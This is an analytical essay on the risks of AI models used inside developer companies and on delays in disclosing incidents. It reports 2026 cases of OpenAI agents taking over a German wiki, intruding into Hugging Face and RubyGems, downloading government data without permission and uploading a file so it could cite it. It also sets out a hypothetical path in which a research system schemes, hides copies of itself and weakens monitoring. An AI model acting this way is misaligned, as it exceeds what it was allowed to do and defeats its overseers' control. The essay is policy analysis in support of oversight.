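In the wiki case, an outsider noticed the agents' activity within nine days but could not have known what it meant. The software developer Simon Willison dates the agents' first posts on DseWiki, a largely dormant site for German-speaking programmers, to 24 May. A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

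Two researchers looking for unauthorised agents on the internet found the edits in late August. Seetharaman and Satter reported the story for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, citing sources who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the researchers suspected that the company had known for longer, because the agents stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. If they are right, OpenAI knew by 22 June, 74 days before the public did. The company has not said when it learned of the activity.

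OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It explained that the wiki activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI had treated misalignment mainly as a research matter to write up in papers and system cards, but it handled the Hugging Face intrusion under its security incident procedure. Outsiders therefore heard of an event within a day or after months, depending on how staff classified it.

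Direct questions did not shorten the lag. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said that OpenAI refused to answer. According to Nolan, the European Commission received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before September, a regulator knew before the public did, and the lag that matters for a response was shorter than 103 days.

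### Time to notice and time to report

The lag is the time a company takes to notice an incident plus the time it then takes to tell anyone. OpenAI has published enough dates to measure each part in some cases.

On 16 September OpenAI released a voluntary reporting scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates of 9 August for one case, 9 July for another and 25 May for several, so OpenAI reported them 38, 69 and 114 days after staff found them. In one of the May cases, a model had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) dates the earliest example of that behaviour to October 2025. OpenAI therefore took about seven months to notice the behaviour and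 nearly four more to publish it, one of the few lags that began in 2025.

In other cases, most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI added four incidents from June to its disclosure page in mid-October, and that it had not known about three of them until August or September. In the cryptocurrency case of 26 June, OpenAI took at least 67 days to notice the payment and then at most about six weeks to publish it. OpenAI marked two of the four incidents as critical. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

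These delays need different remedies. A duty to report can shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, but earlier discovery requires better monitoring. OpenAI says it now monitors all its evaluation traffic and all its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The newest incident on its page in mid-October was from 6 October, so OpenAI disclosed it within ten days. Some recent disclosures have been much faster than those of the spring, although other incidents from the same weeks may not have been disclosed yet.

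OpenAI said it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or had added them to the system cards of newly released models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Relying on system cards is a particular problem for models that stay in-house, because the findings are delayed whenever the launch is, and a model that never launches may never have a system card. A developer can still publish one, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's new framework also separates reports from launches, but it is voluntary, so the company can still withhold a case.

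### Who noticed first

The developer supplied the first public account in at least four of the seven incidents in the table, but this count makes voluntary disclosure look better than it was. All four accounts came after the joint announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July. OpenAI set up its disclosure page in response to that case and promised its reporting framework only after the story about the wiki. Outsiders found the incidents that led to both the page and the framework.

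Volunteers identified further sites used by agents soon after the wiki report appeared, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the same pattern across the industry, where disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the breakout.

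A tester can also supply the signal. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and a public software project while AISI was testing frontier models. AISI discovered the activity through one of its own security alerts and published a report. It did not depend on a developer to discover or announce the problem because it was running the tests itself.

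Victims and volunteers could help only because the agents had left their developer's systems. An agent that damages records inside the company leaves no traces on a public website. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This rightly makes another incident like the one at Hugging Face less likely, but it also removes the accidental evidence that outsiders relied on in the summer of 2026. As a company contains its models better, outsiders depend more on its own reports or on testers it lets in.

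### Cases missing from the record

Both tables understate the lag because they omit incidents that never became public, either because the company didn't notice them or because it stayed silent. They also omit recent incidents that are slow to come out. A list made in autumn 2026 could include an October breach disclosed within a week, but not one that takes a year to come out. Journalists may pay more attention to late disclosures than to prompt ones, which would raise the average lag, but this affects only the cases that somebody has found.

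California's lawsuit gives a rough idea of how many incidents were not made public. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that only 27 of these cases were public, so about two thirds were not. No court has ruled on the allegations, and IBTimes UK cautions that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not represent 80 confirmed attacks. Many of the cases may have been minor.

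Some outsiders probably knew about cases that the public did not. According to Inc. Russia, the state also claims that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents, and that most of these intrusions had never become public. Those organisations could at least repair their own systems. But notifying one victim does not alert the next or help a government see a pattern across many companies.

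The Attorney General demanded information from OpenAI on 30 September and says the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. Without dates for the fifty or more incidents still undisclosed, nobody outside the company can calculate how long they have gone undisclosed.

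## Harms that do not need a product launch

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an unreleased model can do damage outside the company that built it. Someone could also steal such a model, and the people who control it could use it for their own ends. These harms can all occur without a release, so they test the premise that AI risks arise primarily from deployment.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) traces the risks of internal use to two sources. A model may take harmful actions on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor with privileged access may misuse, steal or tamper with it. Either can lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, catastrophic misuse such as developing a biological weapon, or an unauthorised copy of the model's weights. In each case, the model or the person needs means, motive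 and opportunity.

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it lacks the means, motive, or opportunity to cause harm. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from a lack of means to fail first, since models keep getting more capable. Arguments from a lack of opportunity rely on access controls and monitoring, which can fail in unforeseen ways. A very capable model with a role in critical systems would have both the means and the opportunity, so safety would depend largely on the model having no motive. Motive is hard to measure because models sometimes behave well only while someone is testing them.

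This scheme excludes honest errors, such as faulty code that a model writes because the task is too hard for it. It also doesn't treat the company as a possible threat.

### How an internal system differs from a product

Kwon and Casper compare internal and external deployment by configuration, access and application.

| | Product | Internal system |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Refuses harmful requests, filters content and limits use | Often has fewer safeguards and may run code on company servers |
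| Access | Customers work through an interface that limits and logs what they do | Some staff can change its instructions and tools, and other AI systems may call on it |
| Application | Serves customers, with little access to sensitive data | May work on AI research, business strategy or detailed data about users |

An internal system can therefore be more dangerous than the public chatbot even when both use the same underlying model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two reasons why a company might accept this. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, and a company's reputation and sales depend less on a tool that only its staff use. The report also warns that staff may discover a dangerous capability only during their daily work. It acknowledges that much of this was speculative in April 2025,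 because there was no public evidence of what permissions internal systems had.

When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal use, some said before and others said after.

An employee who could rewrite a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, might also instruct the model to serve the employee's own interests. Stix and colleagues cite press reports that the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. Outsiders could examine Grok 3's answers because it was a public product, but they cannot examine those of an internal system.

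If internal use counts as deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor's premise still holds, but it does not support monitoring only products on the market. They endorse regulators' emphasis on the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. But when a model writes the training code for its successor, use and development are the same activity, which a regulator who looks only at products will miss.

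### Theft and leaks

To steal a model, an intruder or a disloyal employee has to reach the weights, copy them out of the company and run them on other computers. The thief can then remove the safeguards with a little further training, or skip that step if the stolen copy is a helpful-only version. A misbehaving model might also copy itself out. In either case, the developer can no longer monitor the copy or switch it off. Stix and colleagues mention that an intruder could also leave the weights where they are and run hidden jobs on the developer's own computers.

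Outsiders would not see the theft of an unreleased model, and even the developer might not notice it. An attack using the stolen model would not necessarily reveal which model the attackers had used. If someone instead posts the weights online, defenders learn of it at once, but attackers can start work on the same day.

According to Delaney and colleagues, an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and perhaps harder, so they consider outside thieves only in collusion with insiders. But the theft of an unreleased model can have worse consequences, because the thief may gain a capability that nobody outside the developer has seen, whereas defenders have had a chance to find out what a released model can do. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. The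 gap between internal and public models could then widen, making the internal ones more attractive to steal. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders.

Gradualists have a fairly good answer to theft. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the shocks that resilience should prepare for. They also use it as an argument against policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, since a single leak can defeat such policies. They would put the main defences where an attacker has to act. Email filters and browser warnings can stop a phishing attack whichever model wrote the message. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a terrorist with a stolen model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Better screening of synthetic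 biology orders would make the materials harder to get.

Such defences work even if nobody knows about the theft, but they are weaker against an unfamiliar kind of attack. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured by the record of automated tools that have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders could too, and they had better access to the systems under test and made the tools a core part of their work. If an unreleased model were stolen, defenders could not use it in this way unless the developer had already shared it with them.

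Early disclosure would help even if the theft went unnoticed, because defenders can learn of a capability before anyone steals the model. Suppose a developer tells software companies in March what its model can do, a thief copies the model in May, and the first attack comes in June. The companies have had three months to prepare. Without the disclosure, they would have had no specific warning.

### Accidents and unauthorised actions

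Stix and colleagues describe how an internal research system might escape its developer's control. A company gives the system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, so staff give it harder projects, more computing power and more autonomy. It then meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews or attempts to change its goal. Whenever it gets around an obstacle and produces better results, its training rewards the evasion as well as the results. In time it regularly evades oversight and hides that it is doing so, behavior that AI researchers call scheming. It might conceal copies of itself, weaken the monitoring software or sabotage safety research.

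This scenario is hypothetical and assumes that evasion would bring rewards and that the developer would keep missing the signs. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen only incompetent forms of scheming, in controlled settings. The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence that AI agents take actions nobody authorised, but they do not show a system gathering power over a long period.

A victim outside the company may notice a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but outsiders cannot observe damage inside the company. For example, a model might corrupt the data its developer uses to train the next model. The public might encounter the resulting flaw months later in a product, with no indication of where it came from.

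Narayanan and Kapoor would control such systems with established engineering methods. The principle of least privilege limits a system's access to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop the system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and audits and continuous monitoring add to these controls. They see deception by an AI system as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage, because defenders can examine the inside of the system. All these methods suit a laboratory, where the developer has better access to the model than anyone else. Stronger defences at other organisations would also help, since an agent that attacks them has to get past their security.

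The methods work only if the developer uses them, and the developer has reasons to relax them. A system that automates research needs code, computing power and permission to run experiments, so even least privilege, which grants only the access a task requires, leaves it with a lot of access. Wider permissions can also give the developer a competitive advantage. Engineers normally review code written by AI, but Stix and colleagues expect that AI may write it too fast for people to check.

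Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will do the most to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This is plausible for errors that hurt the developer, and sabotaged research would hurt it badly, but it is less plausible for harm to others. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to reinforce the market's incentives, but a regulator cannot enforce standards for internal systems it knows nothing about. Their defences therefore work much better against attacks that pass through other organisations' systems than against damage inside the developer's own.

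### Misuse by employees

An employee may have access to a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual safeguards. Delaney and colleagues judge how much danger this adds by comparing the internal model with publicly available ones. If their capabilities are nearly equal, a malicious employee gains little beyond the absence of safeguards. If the internal model is far more capable, the employee may be able to carry out a cyberattack that nobody else could.

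Outsiders might learn of the misuse only when the attack begins. Downstream defences apply much as they do to theft, since a job at an AI company does not help anyone get a dangerous order past a DNA supplier's screening. The developer can also log what employees ask the model to do and look for unusual patterns, which it cannot do with a thief. Gradualists can therefore answer this risk reasonably well if the developer keeps such logs and somebody checks them.

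Restricting access to a model limits who could misuse it, but also leaves fewer people who could witness misuse. Stix and colleagues consider a company in which only the leadership or the board can use the best model. Few people would then know what the model could do, and strict confidentiality agreements could leave its use with almost no oversight.

### Power without products

A company can become dangerously powerful without any employee or model disobeying it. In another scenario from Stix and colleagues, a company uses its best model to improve its own research and pulls ahead of its rivals. If the gains come from better software, the company doesn't need many more chips or data centres, so outsiders who track hardware don't notice. The company can then run many copies of the model around the clock as a workforce. It could outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry it entered,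 while regulators and trade unions struggled to keep up.

Political power could follow without anyone planning it, if governments came to depend on the company's systems for strategic work. People inside the company could also seek it deliberately. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a new model, who might use it to manipulate public opinion or, in the extreme case, to stage a coup by taking over automated military systems. AI could do much of the work of the many conspirators a traditional coup needs, and leave less of a paper trail.

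Such a company would have to sell something, win contracts or trade in financial markets to profit from its advantage, and rivals would notice its success. But they would not immediately understand the cause, and by the time they did, the company might be difficult to restrain.

This is more likely if companies keep their best models off the market. Stix and colleagues argue that they might, because the first company to build a very advanced system could gain an insurmountable lead. Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a superintelligent system, may never sell the models it builds along the way. OpenAI held back its speech-generation tool, Voice Engine, for more than a year.

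In other cases, companies released new capabilities within months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and Delaney and colleagues report that such periods have since become shorter, although their exact length is often unknown. Anthropic sold a model of the same class as Mythos Preview after about three and a half months. Companies also need revenue to pay for computing power, which limits how long most of them could keep their best models to themselves.

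Narayanan and Kapoor count the concentration of power among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, and they consider it a bigger problem than accidents. They also object to "AI organizations", complex groups of AI agents that a developer controls and runs alongside traditional institutions. Stix and colleagues fear something similar. But a company that keeps its best model in-house weakens two of Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies, competition and open models. A free press and strong democratic institutions could still restrain the company if they learned of its advantage in time.

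Downstream defences are also less useful here, because lobbying, winning contracts and entering new markets are ordinary business activities, and there may be no equivalent of a phishing email to block. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that each step that an attacker asks a model to perform can look harmless, because only the attacker knows how the steps fit together. With an undisclosed model, only the company would know how its successes fitted together, and regulators who examined each one might find nothing to stop.

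## Whether automated AI research could outrun outside response

Critics of resilience worry most about the internal use of AI to research the next model. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do this research and produce better systems, which then do it better. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others apply it only to research that AI does fully on its own.

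Recursive self-improvement in the weaker sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at RAND note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code. No company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

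### The argument from compounding progress

The best-known case for a runaway process comes from the authors of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. One of them, Scott Alexander, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Applied to resilience, their argument goes as follows:

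1. AI systems take over most of the AI research inside a laboratory.
2. Better systems do this research better, so each gain speeds up the next.
3. The laboratory can continue without selling anything or asking anyone's permission.
4. Outside institutions learn what AI can do mainly from products that people use.
5. These institutions therefore face a very large jump in capability without having seen any of the steps in between.

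Alexander's reply is mostly about the loop inside the laboratory. The statements about outside institutions come from applying that reply to a policy that relies on evidence from released products.

He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor draw their examples of slow adoption from cautious organisations such as hospitals, whereas the boldest adopters will set the pace. He counts AI laboratories, which are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, among the adopters that matter most. In 2025, he and his co-authors expected the loop to begin within two to ten years. They argue that a laboratory with a superintelligent system could use it to get past other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

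Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's share of AI research would grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees but does not find this reassuring, because he thinks a change can be continuous and still dangerously fast.

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion". Twenty of them rated it a severe and urgent risk. But the sample was small, and experts who agree that such an explosion could happen may still disagree widely about how likely it is.

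### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may speed up AI research, but deny that this would remove the main limits on AI's power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many of these limits are, and should be, outside AI systems, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a hospital can refuse to let even a brilliant system treat patients, and a medical trial takes time no matter who designs it. They think such bottlenecks affect both building and deploying powerful AI. This is why they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, and why they barely mentioned it in their original essay.

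Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can get some knowledge only by trying things in the real world. They compare AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Cars also improve through a loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could expand the driving at each stage. Progress in medicine or economic policy likewise requires experiments on people and organisations, and they expect societies to refuse to let AI developers scale these up quickly.

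Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If self-driving cars needed decades, he suspects it was because AI learns much less than people do from the same data. He sees no reason why AI could not learn more efficiently, or why it should stop at the human level. ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a more efficient system could learn about people from them.

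The comparison with teenagers is a little unfair, since they have practiced seeing and moving for years before their first lesson. Learning more from each observation also does not help when the observations are slow, as in a cancer trial, which has to wait for patients to recover or die.

AI research is less exposed to such delays than medicine or driving. Most experiments run on computers, many finish in hours, and failed ones do not injure pedestrians, as failed tests of self-driving cars can. External limits are therefore a strong reason to doubt that a laboratory could quickly transform medicine or the economy, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could quickly build better models.

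Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in September 2025 that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (RSI), and they suspected that it was worse than other sciences at finding new paradigms. They conceded that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong, because the parts of their view support each other. A government that adopted their policies would therefore have good reason to find out early whether AI research was becoming automated.

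### The shadow evaluations

Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped test how far the automation of AI research has got. Most tests of AI research give an agent a score to improve, such as the speed of a training run, and agents now beat skilled people at some of these tasks. Much research has no such score, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would grade a conference submission. In this method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

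Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the tables given to a model no longer resemble the data it was prepared for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits, and full internet access.

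The original authors rejected both results, giving the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people stepped in only for problems such as a bug in the agent software. Of the eleven co-authors who answered a question about this, nine had expected before the experiment that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

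The team found five kinds of failure in the logs. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They proposed sensible ideas, then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial data. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

The two agents rarely started over. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other failed to build a detector and wrote a paper arguing that none could exist. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent and lost track of their instructions as the days passed. Each paper exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

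Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days but failed in most of the same ways.

Two questions is a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design and how they read the logs. They have published most of the material so that others can check it, and they plan to test more papers and newer models. They don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If a company can get far by improving measurable scores, the failures they found may matter less.

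The experiment also shows how hard it is to study automated AI research from outside. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model on the task because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Their results apply to models that outsiders can use, and a company's own researchers may have a better one.

### An estimate of the feedback loop

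AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether AI already helps enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that it could keep speeding up progress with no increase in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Even full automation would not guarantee this, since new ideas may become harder to find.

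Their loop has three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × k × p > 1.

The return on research, r, is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. The value of k is about 6.5, which is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The last term, p, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. For the product of r, k and p to exceed 1, p has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

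Their estimate of p is rough because nobody has measured it properly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that it makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs to reach the threshold. The engineers would have had to report an almost twelvefold gain for the loop to reach it.

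Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. On the other hand, the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study, and a newer estimate they cite is that it grows tenfold. All else equal, tenfold growth roughly doubles r and lowers the threshold to about 7%.

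| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Against a 15% threshold (efficiency triples each year) | Against a 7% threshold (efficiency grows tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4% | Too weak | Too weak |
| Fourfold | 9% | Too weak | Strong enough |

The right-hand column is only a sensitivity test, because research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers r and raises the threshold again. The estimate is therefore some evidence, though not very strong, that progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

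It is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues believe that p is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Shortages of computing power or data could prevent this acceleration, and so could politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

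Money is another possible limit. In a larger version of the model, revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data, which gives a laboratory a reason to sell its AI. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations, not on current revenue, so a company could keep its best AI off the market for some time if it gave investors a reason to keep paying.

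The strength of the loop does not determine how soon its effects appear. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the delay between improving a model and the resulting rise in research productivity. Internal deployment can shorten this delay, because the developer's researchers can use a model before it is ready for customers.

### Speed without superintelligence

People in this debate often conflate two claims. The superintelligence claim is that automated research will produce systems far more capable than people and able to overcome almost any obstacle. The speed claim is that automated research will make progress too fast for outside institutions to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about external limits is mainly against the superintelligence claim. Even if they are right, the speed claim may still be true, because it does not require such capable systems.

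Kapoor and Narayanan's own discussion of bottlenecks shows why. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the benefit of speeding up only part of a process. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. Suppose AI speeds up half of AI research a hundredfold. Research as a whole then goes only about twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half at the old pace. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the whole goes about nine times as fast.

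Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that where many bottlenecks remain, speeding up some parts of the process even a hundredfold would have a small overall effect. Doubling the pace is small compared with an intelligence explosion, but it is a serious problem for an authority that was only just keeping up. Suppose a laboratory makes a major advance every six months, and outsiders need six months to learn of it and prepare. They are ready for each advance just as the next one arrives. If research goes twice as fast, the laboratory will have made two more advances by the time they are ready, and at nine times the pace it will have made nine. Neither case requires superintelligence or continued acceleration.

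Even a short burst of progress could outrun outside response. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could produce "growth spurts" that end when the parts it helps less limit further progress. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If the software that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency. A spurt that ended after a year would disprove the idea of an unlimited explosion, but it could still end before a legislature passed a law in response.

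The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is most likely in tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as software development and mathematics. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect quick progress on such tasks, though they do not think it will lead to explosive progress. Hacking is probably another such task, since it is easy to check whether an attack on a test system worked. If so, progress could be fastest in a field where attackers can use a new capability without waiting for firms and laws to change.

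Gradualists can reply that employers would still need years to reorganise, even if a laboratory compressed five years of progress into one. That delay is reassuring about jobs, but not about theft, misuse or an accident inside the laboratory. Such rapid progress would weaken the part of resilience that relies on watching for new capabilities and then adjusting, because each adjustment would address a model that the laboratory had already surpassed.

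None of this establishes that the speed claim is true. The shadow evaluations suggest that people still have to do important parts of the research, and Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's unusual jump to causes other than AI speeding up its work. But a few years of progress several times faster than planners assumed could be enough to make a resilience policy fail, even if the probability of superintelligence is not high.

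Narayanan and Kapoor want early notice of such a change, so they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on standard tests, into a warning system for important capability thresholds. It could work well for models that outsiders can run, but the change might appear first in a model they cannot run.

Outsiders have little information about how much AI companies have automated their own research. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a report published in October 2026 as a rare look at how companies are pursuing self-improving AI. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their research AI does, or how much computing they give to AI-directed experiments. To improve their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know how fast algorithmic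 efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research budgets are divided between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They think companies could feasibly publish such figures.

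## What gradualists and others want developers to report

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay already included several tools that could reveal what a company does in-house, such as transparency requirements, adverse-event reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. Adverse-event reporting is of limited use for an unreleased model because it begins only when something has gone wrong. A model that doubles the speed of a company's research would matter to people preparing defences, but it would not count as an adverse event. An early warning system would also miss such a model if it relied on tests that outsiders run themselves.

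### The joint statement

Seven months later, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on something more specific with three of their best-known opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft. It grew out of a workshop at which some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

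Three of the eleven points on which both sides agree concern reporting. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe to use. Independent auditors should evaluate those systems regularly during training and again when it ends. Governments should build the expertise to track the industry, partly to coordinate defences that someone other than an AI company has to put in place. They should also watch for rapid progress made in secret, which both sides consider dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

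The audits matter most for unreleased models. An audit during training can produce evidence about a model that never goes on sale, so in principle it makes gradualists much less dependent on release.

The two sides still disagree about whether automated research would lead to an explosion of capability. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that secrecy would obstruct oversight however transformative AI turns out to be, so their support for disclosure does not depend on who is right. All five want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, the rules companies try to instil in their models, alignment and control methods, safety incidents, and relevant test results.

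The signatories did not define how fast progress has to be before a company must report it, and they used the words "regularly" and "quickly" without setting deadlines. They named the public as the audience but no agency to receive details unsuitable for publication, and they proposed no penalty for withholding them. These omissions are understandable in a statement of principles by people who disagree about much else. But a company could call either a week or three months quick, and the difference could use up most of the time defenders have.

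### Fifteen questions about internal models

Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice already require some reporting on internal use, but let developers decide much of what to report. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose fifteen questions for developers to answer, in four categories. The questions apply to any model, including one available to customers, that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models.

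The questions on capabilities cover how an internal model relates to released ones, how it scores on tests of AI research and programming, and where its abilities differ from those of public models. They also cover what share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones. A shift towards internal use can indicate how fast a company is automating its research, and a model can do much more with more computing. But the same figures could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release and push them to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let developers publish rounded or normalised figures and give regulators the details in confidence.

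Under usage, a developer would list the tasks it gives its models and say whether they typically work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering. It would also report what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. Outsiders could use this to judge how far an internal error might spread. The answers might reveal proprietary methods, though keeping them general would mostly prevent that. They might also embarrass the company or attract a regulator's attention, and Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality cannot remove that risk. From the public's point of view, one purpose of the report is to alert regulators to dangerous practices.

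The developer would also report on its safety mitigations, describing its monitoring and controls, explaining how it has tried to defeat them, and giving its models' scores on tests for misalignment. Outside experts could then look for weaknesses. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems found several new vulnerabilities. A detailed public account of the monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid it, so here too Charnock and colleagues would publish only an outline.

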